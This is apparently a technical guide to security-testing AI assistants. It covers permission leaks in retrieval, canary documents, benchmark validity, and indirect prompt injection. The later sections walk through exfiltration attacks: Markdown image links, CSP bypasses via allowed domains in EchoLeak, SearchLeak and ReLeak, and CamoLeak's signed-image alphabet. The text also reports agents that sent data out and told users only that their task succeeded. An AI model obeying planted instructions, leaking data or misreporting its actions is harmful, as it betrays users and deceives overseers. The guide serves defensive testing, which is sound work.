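A company document may have an access list with hundreds of names and groups, which the file store checks whenever someone opens the file. Retrieval usually searches an index instead, which is a separate copy of the text split into short passages. The index enforces the access list only if someone has built it to do so.

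Search engines rank passages by relevance, and relevance has nothing to do with permission. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the condition for safe retrieval as

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

for a query q, document d, user u and relevance threshold θ. A system that checks only the first half will return the best match, whoever it belongs to. They built three fictional tenants (customers sharing one system) with 100 documents each and had users from one ask for another's material 300 times. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of these probes brought back at least one forbidden passage, and with the check none did. The high figure is almost built into the design, since the probes asked for documents that were there to find. It shows that ranking offers no protection, and it says little about how often real products leak.

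*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways to add permissions to an assistant's search. A company can store the access list with every passage and filter during the search, but the copied list goes stale. If Tom leaves a project on Monday and the index updates on Friday, the assistant can still quote the project's files to him until then. A company can also keep a separate collection for each group, which isolates the groups well but multiplies the storage. The easiest method is to search everything and then drop the passages the user isn't allowed to see, but it is also the weakest, because a single faulty filter can let those passages reach the model.

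Measurements from 2026 differ enormously, mostly because they count different things. A survey, *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), cites a result by Rohith Namboothiri in which search-then-filter pipelines exposed unauthorized context in 86.1% of queries. The survey groups this with studies of what systems retrieve rather than what users receive. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated bugs in an otherwise working filter and found leaks in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%). Filtering by row inside the database reduced this to zero. None of these figures is an estimate for the average office assistant, but all of them favour checking permissions before or during the search.

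Late filtering has other problems. In Arceo and Narsing's test it never leaked, but in a collection of 50,000 passages it returned almost none of the documents the user was entitled to see, because other tenants' passages filled the results list before the filter removed them. Private information can also leak even when the filter works. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes how a user can infer from search scores which words private documents contain, if the search engine computes its ranking statistics over all documents, including private ones. Thornton (2026) found that a permitted passage can lead to forbidden ones when the system follows links from it through a knowledge graph, a network of connected facts.

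Text can also reach the wrong reader without a new search. To save money, a system may cache its answers and reuse them for repeated questions. If it looks up cached answers by the wording of the question alone, a trainee can receive an answer written for the finance director. A summary of two documents usually has no access list of its own. In a shared channel, the assistant may fetch a file using one employee's permissions and post the contents where everyone can read them. The Cloud Security Alliance describes this gap as a check at retrieval with none at output.

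Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, offers a rule for memory that covers several of these cases. Each stored item keeps a list of the people who were present when the agent learned it. The agent may use the item later only if everyone now present is on that list, and a summary that can't be split gets only the people who appear on the lists of all its sources. So if Alice and Bob heard one fact, and Alice and Carol heard another, a summary of both may go to Alice but not to Bob or Carol. (The agent's owner is on every list.)

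In a test on 10,000 generated conversation histories, memory without this rule put at least one forbidden item into 82% of the contexts given to the model. With the rule, none of 200,000 contexts contained one. The histories included many similar facts about other people, so 82% is probably higher than most offices would see. More important for scanning, Liu also points out that a model may read a forbidden item and still give an acceptable answer, in which case grading the answer can't detect the exposure.

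### Why random questions miss a few bad files

Suppose a company has indexed 100,000 documents, and 20 of them are wrongly readable from the scanner's account. The scan sends 500 prompts, and each one retrieves five documents at random, or 2,500 retrievals in all. The chance that it touches none of the 20 is

(1 − 20/100,000)²⁵⁰⁰ = 0.9998²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

So the scan has a 61% chance of reaching none of the bad files. The tester would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of reaching at least one, and could still miss the other 19.

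Real retrieval isn't random. A tester who asks about salaries and redundancies is more likely to retrieve something sensitive, while a standard set of jailbreak prompts will probably keep returning the same few irrelevant documents. Recognizing a leak is harder than triggering one, because the assistant can answer a question about the travel budget from a file that the user shouldn't be able to read, and the answer looks like all the others. The remaining 39% is therefore the chance of retrieving such a file, and the chance of recognizing it from the transcript is much lower.

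### Canary documents for each permission group

Canary documents test permissions directly instead of relying on chance. The tester writes one document for each permission group, gives it a unique code and a distinctive subject, and stores it with the group's files. Every test account then asks about every canary. With twelve groups and one account in each, that makes 144 queries. Only the twelve in which an account asks about its own group's canary should find the document. A code that appears in a response to any of the other 132 proves a breach and identifies both the group whose file leaked and the account that received it.

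The twelve permitted queries test whether the assistant can find the canary at all. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, tested whether assistants would reveal facts that the person asking should not get. Often they did not reveal a fact only because they had failed to find it. In an audit of one keyword-based system, the conversation containing the fact fell outside the top ten results for 76.7% of the 73 protected questions. Such a system could reveal the fact to someone who words the question better. If the entitled account gets the canary with the same wording, the tester can rule out a failed search as the reason the other account did not.

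It's best to look for the canary code in the retrieved passages as well as the reply. Checking the passages requires a retrieval log, and therefore grey-box access. The tester can also use canaries to measure how long the index takes to reflect a permission change, by removing an account from a group, repeating the query every few minutes, and noting when the document stops appearing. To test the cache, the tester asks a question from the entitled account, then repeats it word for word from another account.

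Canaries test a group's access rule, so they won't reveal 20 ordinary files whose individual permissions are wrong. To find those files, an engineer can compare the access list in the file store with the copy in the index for all 100,000 documents. This requires no prompts or model and finds every stale copy, but it misses confidential files that the store itself lets everyone open.

### Files that were already open to too many people

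If someone once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, an assistant that quotes it to a trainee is acting within the trainee's permissions. The trainee could already have opened the file but didn't know it existed. The problem is the file's access list, so changing the assistant won't fix it. When an assistant reveals something a user shouldn't see, a tester can find the cause by logging in as that user and opening the file directly. If access is denied, the retrieval system bypassed the file's permissions; otherwise, the permissions are too broad.

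Companies can label emails as confidential and set data-loss-prevention policies that keep Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, a code error caused Copilot Chat to summarize labelled emails anyway. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, dates the error to 21 January. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reports that the emails were in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft said that nobody had seen information they weren't already authorized to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objected that this misses the purpose of the labels. The objection is fair, because a company that uses the labels wants to keep the text away from the assistant, whoever is asking.

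Opening the email directly would not have revealed this fault, because the user had permission to open it. A labelled canary would have revealed it, but only in a folder the bug affected. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a similar test using an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents. The fix had already reached the tested system, so the result confirms the repair but doesn't show how Copilot behaved before it. While the bug was active, a tester with a single canary in the inbox could have received the same answer even as Copilot was summarizing the drafts.

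## Instructions hidden in documents and tool results

Even if every permission check works, an agent can end up serving a stranger with an honest user's rights. That is the aim of an indirect prompt injection. In the online shop it could go like this:

1. A stranger places a cheap order. In the delivery-note field he types an instruction to send the shop's open orders to an email address he controls.
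2. The shop's software stores the note with the order.
3. The next morning a support clerk asks the agent which open orders have delivery problems. The agent searches the order database, and the harness adds the stranger's order, note included, to the model's input.
4. The model either treats the note as information about a parcel or follows it as an instruction.
5. If it follows the note, it calls the email tool and the harness sends the message. The clerk gets an ordinary summary of delivery problems.

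The clerk has the right to list all the orders, so a permission check on the lookup would pass.

The attack can also fail at any step, often for reasons unrelated to the model's judgment. The software may cut the note short, or the search may never retrieve it. A tester who credits the model for such a failure will overestimate its resistance to the attack.

### How planted text reaches the model

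Many products accept text from strangers. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists product reviews, support tickets and public web pages as examples. One poisoned document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and a filter that scans only the user's message can't detect it.

If the text is in a file such as a Word document or PDF, software first has to parse it into plain text, and the result can differ from the page a person sees. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a compliance report with a false security certification in text formatted as hidden. A human reviewer wouldn't see it in the normal view, but two common extraction tools passed it on as ordinary report content. Extraction tools also dropped text that people do see, including headers, footnotes and text boxes, so an instruction that a tester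 plants in a footnote may never reach the model.

PDFs have the same problem. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) studies files whose extracted text doesn't match the visible page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDFs, locates the weakness in the ingestion stage, because the attacker's first task is to get text into the version of the document that the system reads and the user doesn't inspect, and this doesn't require defeating the model.

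Some products clean incoming text. The test pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) can remove off-screen web content and invisible characters before it splits pages into passages. The splitting also matters, because a long instruction can end up in two passages and a search may return only one of them. According to *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), default passage lengths in common retrieval products range from about 500 to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), often with some overlap.

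Retrieval is probably the step that tests skip most often. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious text in 11 standard document collections and ran 100 natural queries on each. Text not adapted to the search never appeared among the top five results. They criticize earlier tests that guaranteed delivery, for example by planting the attack in the newest email and then having the user ask about the "latest email". Retrieval still isn't a dependable defence, because text tuned to the search system reached the top five almost every time on most of the collections.

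Keeping planted instructions out of a model's input is different from stopping the model from obeying them. In *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 planted instructions reached the model's input without a filter, and a filter kept out 83 of them. But the researchers confirmed no hijacked answers even without the filter, so they could not estimate how much the filter reduced successful attacks.

Once the text arrives, the model has to work out who is speaking. Markers in its input separate the user's words from tool results, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models also infer the speaker from a passage's style and from plain statements about who wrote it, both of which an attacker can fake. The more strongly a model's internal activity identified a planted command as the user's, the more often the attack succeeded.

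### Why pasting the text into the chat is a different test

Text pasted into the chat box arrives as the user's own message rather than as part of a document or tool result. It also occupies a different position in the model's input, passes through different filters, and becomes the user's task instead of interrupting it.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, gave ten open-weight models identical malicious text in different places to measure the effect of its source. In 24 of the 98 cases, the text arrived in a tool's output, as in the delivery-note attack. In those cases, the text succeeded 6.7% of the time on the five models whose makers advertise them for agent use and 16.7% on the five general-purpose models. When the text was in the user's message, with the same tools and scoring rule, the success rates were about 19 and 27 percentage points higher, respectively.

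That suggests that a chat test overstates the danger, but tools also made a large difference. Across all 98 cases, adding tools while leaving the text in the user's message raised compliance from 24% to 53% for the agent models and from 54% to 78% for the others. A tester who pastes the text into a model provider's plain chat API changes both the source and the tools. These changes push the result in opposite directions, and no fixed correction would turn the chat score into the score for planted text.

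Even within the tool channel, an attack's success can depend on where the text appears. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. The attack succeeded on Gemini 3 Flash 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs among the 13 models, 35 changed order between the ranking for outputs and the ranking for descriptions. The largest gaps came from a few models, though. For the median model, the higher of the two success rates was only 1.4 percentage points above the rate for tool outputs.

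Products often check chat messages and documents separately, so the filters differ. A chat filter may block an instruction pasted into the chat but would never check the same instruction in a delivery note, while a document cleaner may remove hidden text that the chat box would have accepted.

Whether an agent's action is a failure depends on what the user asked for. Emailing an order list may be correct if the clerk requested it, but it is clearly a failure if the clerk asked about late parcels and the agent sent the list to a stranger. When a tester pastes the instruction directly into the prompt, there is no separate user request for the agent to violate.

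### What a valid test needs

In a valid test, the tester plants text where an outsider could write, such as a delivery note or a message to the shop's support mailbox. Text planted in the shop's own returns policy would test an attack that needs an insider. The tester then gives the agent a harmless task that leads it to read the text, such as the clerk's question about delivery problems.

The tester also needs proof that the planted instruction reached the model. The best evidence is a log of the model's input that contains a canary the tester placed inside the instruction. A canary elsewhere in the document is weaker evidence, because the parser can keep the canary and drop the instruction. Without such a log, the tester can replace the instruction with an invented fact in the same place and formatting, then ask the agent about it. A correct answer shows that text in that place can reach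 the model, but not that the instruction did so in each attack run.

Finally, the success condition has to include the arguments of a tool call that the harness executed. In the shop, that means an email call with the tester's own address as the recipient.

A clear condition also leaves graders less room to disagree. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two graders assessed the same 14,560 agent runs. Their rates of complete success were similar, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but one counted partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%.

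### AgentDojo and generated environments

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built much of this into a public benchmark. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, where the agent has to choose its own tools and its actions change the stored data. Earlier tests often gave a model one piece of hostile data and examined its next step.

The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Each user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 16 × 9 = 144 cases for the bank and 629 across all four settings. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to solve it, so the researchers could place the hostile text where the agent would read it during the task.

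Code then inspects the environment to decide whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a judge model because an injection that fools the agent could fool the judge as well. They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
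- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

The first two measures keep an agent from scoring well by doing nothing. In the 2024 results, weaker models were often harder to attack, probably because they couldn't carry out the attacker's task either. The measures also help assess defences. Making the model pick its tools before reading any outside data cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. This defence can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases.

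These scores are out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 task combinations in it and describes a useful control, in which the user directly asks the agent to carry out the attacker's goal. If the agent can't do it even then, its failure in the attack run is little evidence of security.

People wrote AgentDojo's test environments by hand, so adding new ones takes a lot of work. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) uses language models to write the environments as working programs. It looks for free-text fields, such as comments or email bodies, that one tool can write and another can read. It then runs the user's task without an attack and keeps only the fields that the agent reads along the way. Only 28 of 51 candidate environments had a usable field, so checking for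 one before an attack seems well worth the effort.

The resulting benchmark has 512 tools and 87 tasks. Each task takes about 16 steps on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo. Code checks the final state, and its results matched human reviewers' judgments more than 95% of the time.

Mou and colleagues wrapped each instruction in six wordings. Depending on the wording, attacks on GPT-5 scored from 1% to 59% and attacks on DeepSeek V3.2 from 1% to 75%, with credit given for partly completed attacks. The wording that scored 1% on both models was familiar from earlier benchmarks. Attacks also worked better when the agent encountered them early in its task, when they came near the end of a tool's response, and when the tool returned free text instead of a structured format. Resisting an attack with one wording in one place is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist others.

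Mou and colleagues caution that their synthetic environments don't directly estimate risk in real products. The reachability check shows only that the agent reads the field in a clean run. Another model, or the same model on another attempt, may take a different route, so the tester still needs to record delivery in every attack run.

### An audit that changed the results

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, September 2026) shows what can happen without these checks. It audits an existing benchmark of indirect injection, which it doesn't name.

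The benchmark's harness planted an instruction only if a free-text field in the test file matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing and gave no error message. As a result, 39 of the 43 attack instructions never reached the environment, but all 43 tests ran and counted as attacks.

The harness also recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the arguments. Many of the ordinary tasks needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and ran the database query its user had asked for could count as compromised. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs by tool name and by arguments. The attack success rate was 21.7% by tool name and 1.2% by arguments. Scoring by tool name had mislabelled 53 runs.

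Ordinary tasks also sometimes failed because the files they mentioned didn't exist, and the benchmark counted these failures as the defence blocking legitimate work. Even a system with no defence had a high rate of these "false rejections", which pointed to the error. The harness saved only overall percentages, so nobody could have found any of these problems from the published results.

Shaw then built a new harness that will not start if a planted instruction has no valid location, if the user's task would never read it, or if the attacker's goal could never register as a success. It also saves a full record of each run. Attacks on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 62.8% of the time in the audited benchmark. In the new harness, they succeeded in 0 of 43 cases, although the model used the tool that returned the planted text in 41 of them.

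The fall from 62.8% to zero can't be attributed to the scoring errors alone, because the old harness repeated one crude instruction dozens of times, while the new tests used 43 subtler ones. The model might still obey the crude one. A result of 0 in 43 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Shaw didn't adapt the attacks to each defence, as a determined attacker would, and the environment had only five simulated tools. Shaw therefore concludes only that a valid test does not reproduce the old figure, not that the model is safe.

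One attack in 43 succeeded against the frontier model in the study, GPT-5.6 Terra, when it had no added defence. The agent sent out the data and told the user only that the requested task had succeeded. An endpoint scan would have recorded a normal reply. One case can't show how often agents leave out such things, but *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) has more evidence on a related problem. In its tests, someone the user knew, such as a friend, sent a message asking the agent to change the user's task. In about half of the runs where the agent read the message, it did what the message asked and reported success to the user.

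### Exposure rate

The exposure rate is the share of test runs in which the planted text reached the agent. An attack can't succeed without exposure, which gives

success rate in all runs = exposure rate × success rate in exposed runs.

An attack success rate of 5% can come from an agent that always reads the hidden instructions but obeys them only 5% of the time, or from one that rarely reads them, in 5% of runs, but obeys whenever it does. The second agent is far more dangerous to a customer whose task leads it to the instructions.

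Low exposure also shrinks the sample. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks on the shop and none succeeds. If the agent read the note every time, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3%. If it read the note in only ten runs, the upper bound on the success rate when the agent reads the note is about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) at the same confidence level.

Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, argue that a low attack success rate is evidence of robustness only when agents usually encounter the attack. They tested web agents, working alone or in teams, on an attack in which a forum post offered a fake fix for a checkout error and led the agent to upload the user's login session to a hostile site. GPT-5.2 gave up the session in 61% of its 72 runs, but in 21% it never reached the post. When it did reach the post, it gave up the session 77% of the time.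 Malla and Siby label a run inconclusive if the agent neither reached the post nor warned the user. They count a run as a successful defence if the agent avoided the post and warned the user, which seems fair because the avoidance was deliberate.

Lia and Dipta found lower exposure across 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In runs that combined an injection with other hazards, the injected text reached the agent 56.0% of the time on average. Agents followed it in 10.2% of all runs and in 19.5% of the runs where it reached them. (These figures are averaged across models, so multiplying 56.0% by 19.5% doesn't give exactly 10.2%.) Stronger agents encountered more of the injected text, probably because they get further with their tasks. Upgrading to a stronger model could therefore increase exposure even if the new model is no more likely to follow the injections it encounters.

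Exposure to the injected text doesn't explain every difference. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, encountered the text in 90% to 95% of runs regardless of wording. Once it had, its resistance ranged from 21% to 72% depending on the wording. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 20 runs, but counting exposure and resistance separately makes it possible to tell their effects apart.

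Sometimes an attack fails because of a fault in the product. Malla and Siby examined 26 failed attacks on teams of GPT agents. In 22 of them, an agent had concluded that it lacked a tool it needed, although the tool was available elsewhere in the team. Someone who looked only at the success rate would credit these failures to the product's security, and a developer who later fixed the fault could make the attack work.

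## What the client displays and fetches

In the delivery-note attack, the agent sent the shop's orders out with its email tool. Removing that tool doesn't prevent leaks, because the reply itself can carry the data. The effect of a reply depends on the client, the program that displays it. A scanner receives the reply as a string in JSON (a format for exchanging data between programs), where an image link is just characters. The shop's chat widget renders the same string as part of a web page, and the browser may then load the image. A messaging app may fetch a preview of a link, and a terminal may execute control codes. A test of the model's API therefore leaves out the client, which can leak data without any further action by the model.

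### How loading an image sends data out

Many chat products let the model format its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. In the shop, the attack could go like this:

1. A stranger's delivery note tells the agent to end its summary with an image, and to put the customers' names into the image's web address.
2. The support clerk asks about late parcels, and the model writes a summary followed by the image link.
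3. The clerk's browser displays the reply and requests the image from the stranger's server.
4. The server records the address in the request, including the names.

The request alone delivers the data, so the image doesn't have to exist. The clerk may see a broken-image icon, or nothing if the image is one transparent pixel. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these attacks, wrote in June 2025 that a dozen products had already had a version of this flaw, in which private data goes into a link's address.

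Developers have three common defences. Link redaction removes outside addresses from the reply before the user sees it. A content security policy (CSP), which a website sends to the browser with a page, lists the domains from which the page may load each type of content, such as images, fonts or scripts. The browser refuses to load anything else. An image proxy is a server that fetches outside images on the browser's behalf. It hides the reader's network address from the outside server, but that server still receives the image's address unless the proxy restricts what it fetches.

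A CSP controls only the browser. If an allowed domain hosts a service that will fetch any address it receives, the browser can contact that service, which then contacts the attacker.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. It let an outsider steal company data by sending an email, even if the recipient never opened it or clicked on anything. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a case study of the attack based on public information. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack, so their study doesn't independently confirm the discoverers' own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

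Microsoft used a classifier to look for planted instructions in incoming content. Aim Labs got past it with an email whose instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The instructions included a request not to refer to the email, for "compliance" reasons, so Copilot left it out of its answer.

Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot then searched the mail, files and Teams chats that the employee could open. The researchers had written a long email covering many everyday office topics so that different questions would match different parts of it. Once Copilot retrieved the email, its input contained both the outsider's instructions and the company's private data. Copilot followed the instructions by picking out the most sensitive information and putting it into a web address.

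Link redaction should have stopped the address from appearing in the reply. Copilot removed outside links written in the usual Markdown form, with the address right after the link text. The filter missed Markdown's other form, which puts the address on a separate line and refers to it by a label. The employee still had to click the link, but the filter had the same gap for images, which the browser loads by itself.

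The CSP then stopped the browser from loading an image from the attacker's domain, so the researchers searched the allowed domains for a service that would fetch other addresses. SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, would do this only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Microsoft Teams would do it without an invitation, so the final attack used an image address on Teams that contained the attacker's address and the stolen data. When the browser requested the image, Teams contacted the attacker's server.

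Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft made its first repairs in April 2025 and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, saying it had no evidence of real attacks and customers didn't need to do anything.

If a tester had planted the email properly but saved only Copilot's reply, a scanner could have flagged the image link in the text, but not determined whether any data left. An image on the attacker's own domain leaked nothing because the browser blocked it, while an image on a Microsoft domain leaked the data. A judge reading the two replies might well have rated the one with the Microsoft link as safer.

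### The same product a year later

*SearchLeak*, a June 2026 report by the security firm Varonis, describes a one-click attack on Copilot's enterprise search. The victim clicked a link that went to a genuine Microsoft page and contained a search query. Copilot treated the query as instructions, searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address. A subject line can be enough to do damage because some services put login codes in it.

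Microsoft's page wrapped the finished reply in a code block so that the browser would show any markup as plain text. But the page displayed the reply as the model wrote it and added the code block only at the end, after the browser had already requested the image. The finished page showed the image tag as harmless text, so a tester who checked only that page could have concluded that the defence worked.

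The request also had to pass the CSP, which allowed images from Bing. Bing's search-by-image service fetched the outside address from its own servers, and that request delivered the data. Ravia had published Copilot's full list of allowed image domains a year earlier, and Bing was already on it. Microsoft patched the flaw as CVE-2026-42824.

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like EchoLeak, they needed no click, and the same team, now called Cato AI Labs, found them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes their shared first step, in which an employee asks an ordinary question and Copilot retrieves an unread email containing instructions.

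In the first attack, Copilot put confidential data into an image address, and the browser's request went through Bing. Antipov (2026) notes the similarity to SearchLeak in a Russian news report, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, after Varonis had announced Microsoft's patch for SearchLeak, so that patch probably left the Bing route open. Microsoft fixed the new image flaw on 15 November.

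The other two attacks didn't depend on the client. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that in one, Copilot generated a file containing a link that Microsoft's background software later fetched, and in the other, Copilot ran code in a supposedly isolated environment. Cato knew of no customers affected by any of the three attacks.

These repeats affect how a team should retest a fixed flaw. Sending the old EchoLeak reply through the patched product would have shown that the Teams route no longer worked, but the Bing route needed its own test. Varonis recommends reviewing every allowed domain for services that fetch addresses supplied by users. That review can be slow. Ravia describes "some tedious digging" through Microsoft's services, and an outside tester has no complete list of what each domain can do. Microsoft's engineers could make one much more easily.

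### Proxies, previews and terminals

A 2025 attack called CamoLeak bypassed GitHub's image proxy. Omer Mayraz of Legit Security hid instructions in a pull request, a proposed change to a software project, using a comment format that GitHub doesn't display. When a developer asked GitHub Copilot Chat about the pull request, the assistant read the hidden comment while working with the developer's permissions, which could include access to private code.

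GitHub's proxy, Camo, fetches an outside image only if its address has a valid signature from GitHub. The model couldn't sign a new address that contained a stolen password, so Mayraz obtained signed addresses in advance for a set of invisible images, one for each letter and symbol. Mayraz then instructed Copilot to spell out the secret in these images, and the order in which the requests reached Mayraz's server revealed the text. GitHub responded in August 2025 by turning off all images in Copilot Chat.

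Reddy and Gujral list a signed image proxy among the measures that should stop an attack like EchoLeak, but their ratings are theoretical. CamoLeak shows that a signature isn't enough if an attacker can get one for an image on their own server. Turning images off is cruder but leaves the attacker fewer options, and a support chat seldom needs images from outside addresses.

Messaging apps create a similar problem with ordinary links. When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack's servers usually fetch the page to make a preview. Anthropic's Slack connector, which let an AI application post messages, left these previews on. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an agent could be tricked into posting a link with private data in its address, which Slack would then fetch without anyone clicking (CVE-2025-34072). Scanning the model's prompts and responses would at most have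 recorded the link, not Slack's request for the page. Anthropic had already stopped maintaining the connector when Rehberger reported the problem.

Terminals treat certain control codes in text as commands to change colours, move the cursor or erase a line. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in April 2025 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, didn't filter these codes from tool descriptions and outputs. The firm tested version 0.2.76, which is long out of date. An attacker could use the codes to hide instructions from the user while the model still read them. A saved log that shows control codes as ordinary characters would make the hidden text easy to see, so someone reading the log wouldn't see what the user saw.

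Clients differ even within one vendor's products. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post about CVE-2026-24299 on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, found that the CSP varied between the web domains that host Microsoft's Copilots. The rules for fonts were looser than those for images, and a style instruction that loaded a font could send data to an outside server. At first the attack needed the user to open a preview pane, because the page didn't process the HTML until then. A test on one of these pages with the preview closed could have missed the attack.

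### Testing through the real client

The remedy is to run the product as users do and record what it requests. For a website, a tool such as Playwright can operate a real browser, type into the chat box and log the browser's traffic. For a phone app, the tester can route the phone's traffic through a recording proxy. Both methods need only an ordinary user's access, so a company can use them to test an assistant it buys from another company.

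Recording has to start before the model begins its reply, because SearchLeak's request left before the reply was complete. The tester plants a canary in data the agent can read, then searches the full address of every request for the canary and its common encodings. This includes requests to the vendor's own domains, since a search limited to unfamiliar domains would have missed EchoLeak's request to Teams. Blocked requests are also worth keeping, because a blocked image means that the model produced the link and only the CSP stopped it.

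A leak happens only if the model writes a dangerous reply and the client acts on it. Testing these separately saves a lot of work. With grey-box access, the tester can replace the model's output with a fixed reply and send it to every client the product has, such as the desktop site, the phone app and the Slack version. If one client fetches an image and another doesn't, the difference must come from the client or the software that delivers the reply to it. The table gives a small set of test replies. A callback server is a server the tester runs to record any request that reaches it.

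| The fixed reply contains | What the client or its vendor might do | Where the tester looks |
|---|---|---|
| An outside image, in each form that Markdown allows | Load the image | The client's request log |
| An image on an allowed domain that fetches other addresses | Pass the request on to an outside server | The request log and the callback server |
| A style instruction that loads a font | Load the font | The request log |
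| An ordinary link | Fetch a preview | The callback server |
| Terminal control codes | Hide or overwrite text | A screen capture beside the raw output |
| Invisible characters | Copy text that the user can't see | The clipboard beside the screen |

The test must insert the fixed replies before link redaction and stream them in pieces, as the model's own replies would arrive. Inserting them later skips the filter that EchoLeak bypassed, and sending them all at once removes the delay that SearchLeak used. A buyer who can't replace the model's output can ask the assistant to write the test reply, but it may refuse, and the product may treat a URL typed by the user differently from one in an email.

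If each exchange takes 20 seconds in a real client, sending 10,000 prompts one after another would take about 56 hours, while trying 20 fixed replies on four clients would take about 27 minutes. It therefore makes sense to run the large prompt set through the API, the fixed replies through every client after each update, and a smaller sample of full attacks in the real client. Most of the work is probably in setting up and maintaining the clients. A redesigned chat page can break the script that operates it, and some phone apps won't connect through a recording proxy.

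Searching for a canary can also miss a leak. In CamoLeak, each request stood for one character, so the secret never appeared in any single address. To catch this, the tester has to compare the number and order of requests with those from a run of the same user task without an attack. Twenty extra image requests after a question about a pull request would be suspicious whatever their addresses were.

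The client's log also leaves out requests that start on the vendor's servers. According to Antipov, the data in ReLeak's file attack left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, and the employee didn't have to open the file.

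## Catching data that leaves by another route

When a vendor's server sends the data out, as in ReLeak's file attack, neither the reply nor the browser's log shows it. The tester can still record the request by planting an address that leads to a callback server and checking whether anything contacts that server. Web testers call this out-of-band testing because the evidence doesn't come back in the application's response. The tester usually needs only an ordinary account on the product, so a company can use the method on an assistant that another company hosts.

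### A method from web security

Stuttard (2015), in *Introducing Burp Collaborator*, presented a callback server built into Burp Suite, PortSwigger's web-testing program. Conventional web testing examines only the application's response, so it misses flaws that don't change its content or timing. With Burp Collaborator, the tester submits input that would make a vulnerable application contact an outside server, and that contact proves the flaw. In a 2010 test by Doupé and colleagues, the only scanner that caught the silent command flaw had to measure a delay, whereas a callback server would have needed only one request.

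Miessler wrote in *Capturing Out-of-band Interactions During Web Assessments* (2015) that advanced testers had done this by hand for years. PortSwigger's *The history of OAST in Burp Suite* calls the earlier methods "cumbersome and underutilized". Burp Collaborator is part of a paid product, but csbygb's *Out of band Servers* lists the open-source interactsh as a free alternative.

Burp puts a random, one-time identifier in each input so that it can match late requests to the tests that caused them. For example, a tester might submit a script through a public form, and the script might run a day later when an administrator opens a page the tester can't see. The administrator's browser then contacts the callback server, and Burp uses the identifier to trace the request to the form field that accepted the script.

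### Setting up the test for an assistant

For the online shop, a test could go like this:

1. The tester registers a domain, here tester.example, and runs both its name server and a web server. Both log everything that reaches them.
2. The tester creates an identifier for each test, such as k7q2, and writes down the wording and location it belongs to. The address for this test is k7q2.tester.example.
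3. The tester creates an order for a fictitious customer and enters a canary, otter4419, as the delivery code.
4. The tester emails the shop's support mailbox an instruction to look up that code and send it to the test address. The canary itself is not in the email.
5. From a test account, a clerk asks the agent to summarize the new mail.
6. The tester waits, then uses the identifier to match each hit to its test.

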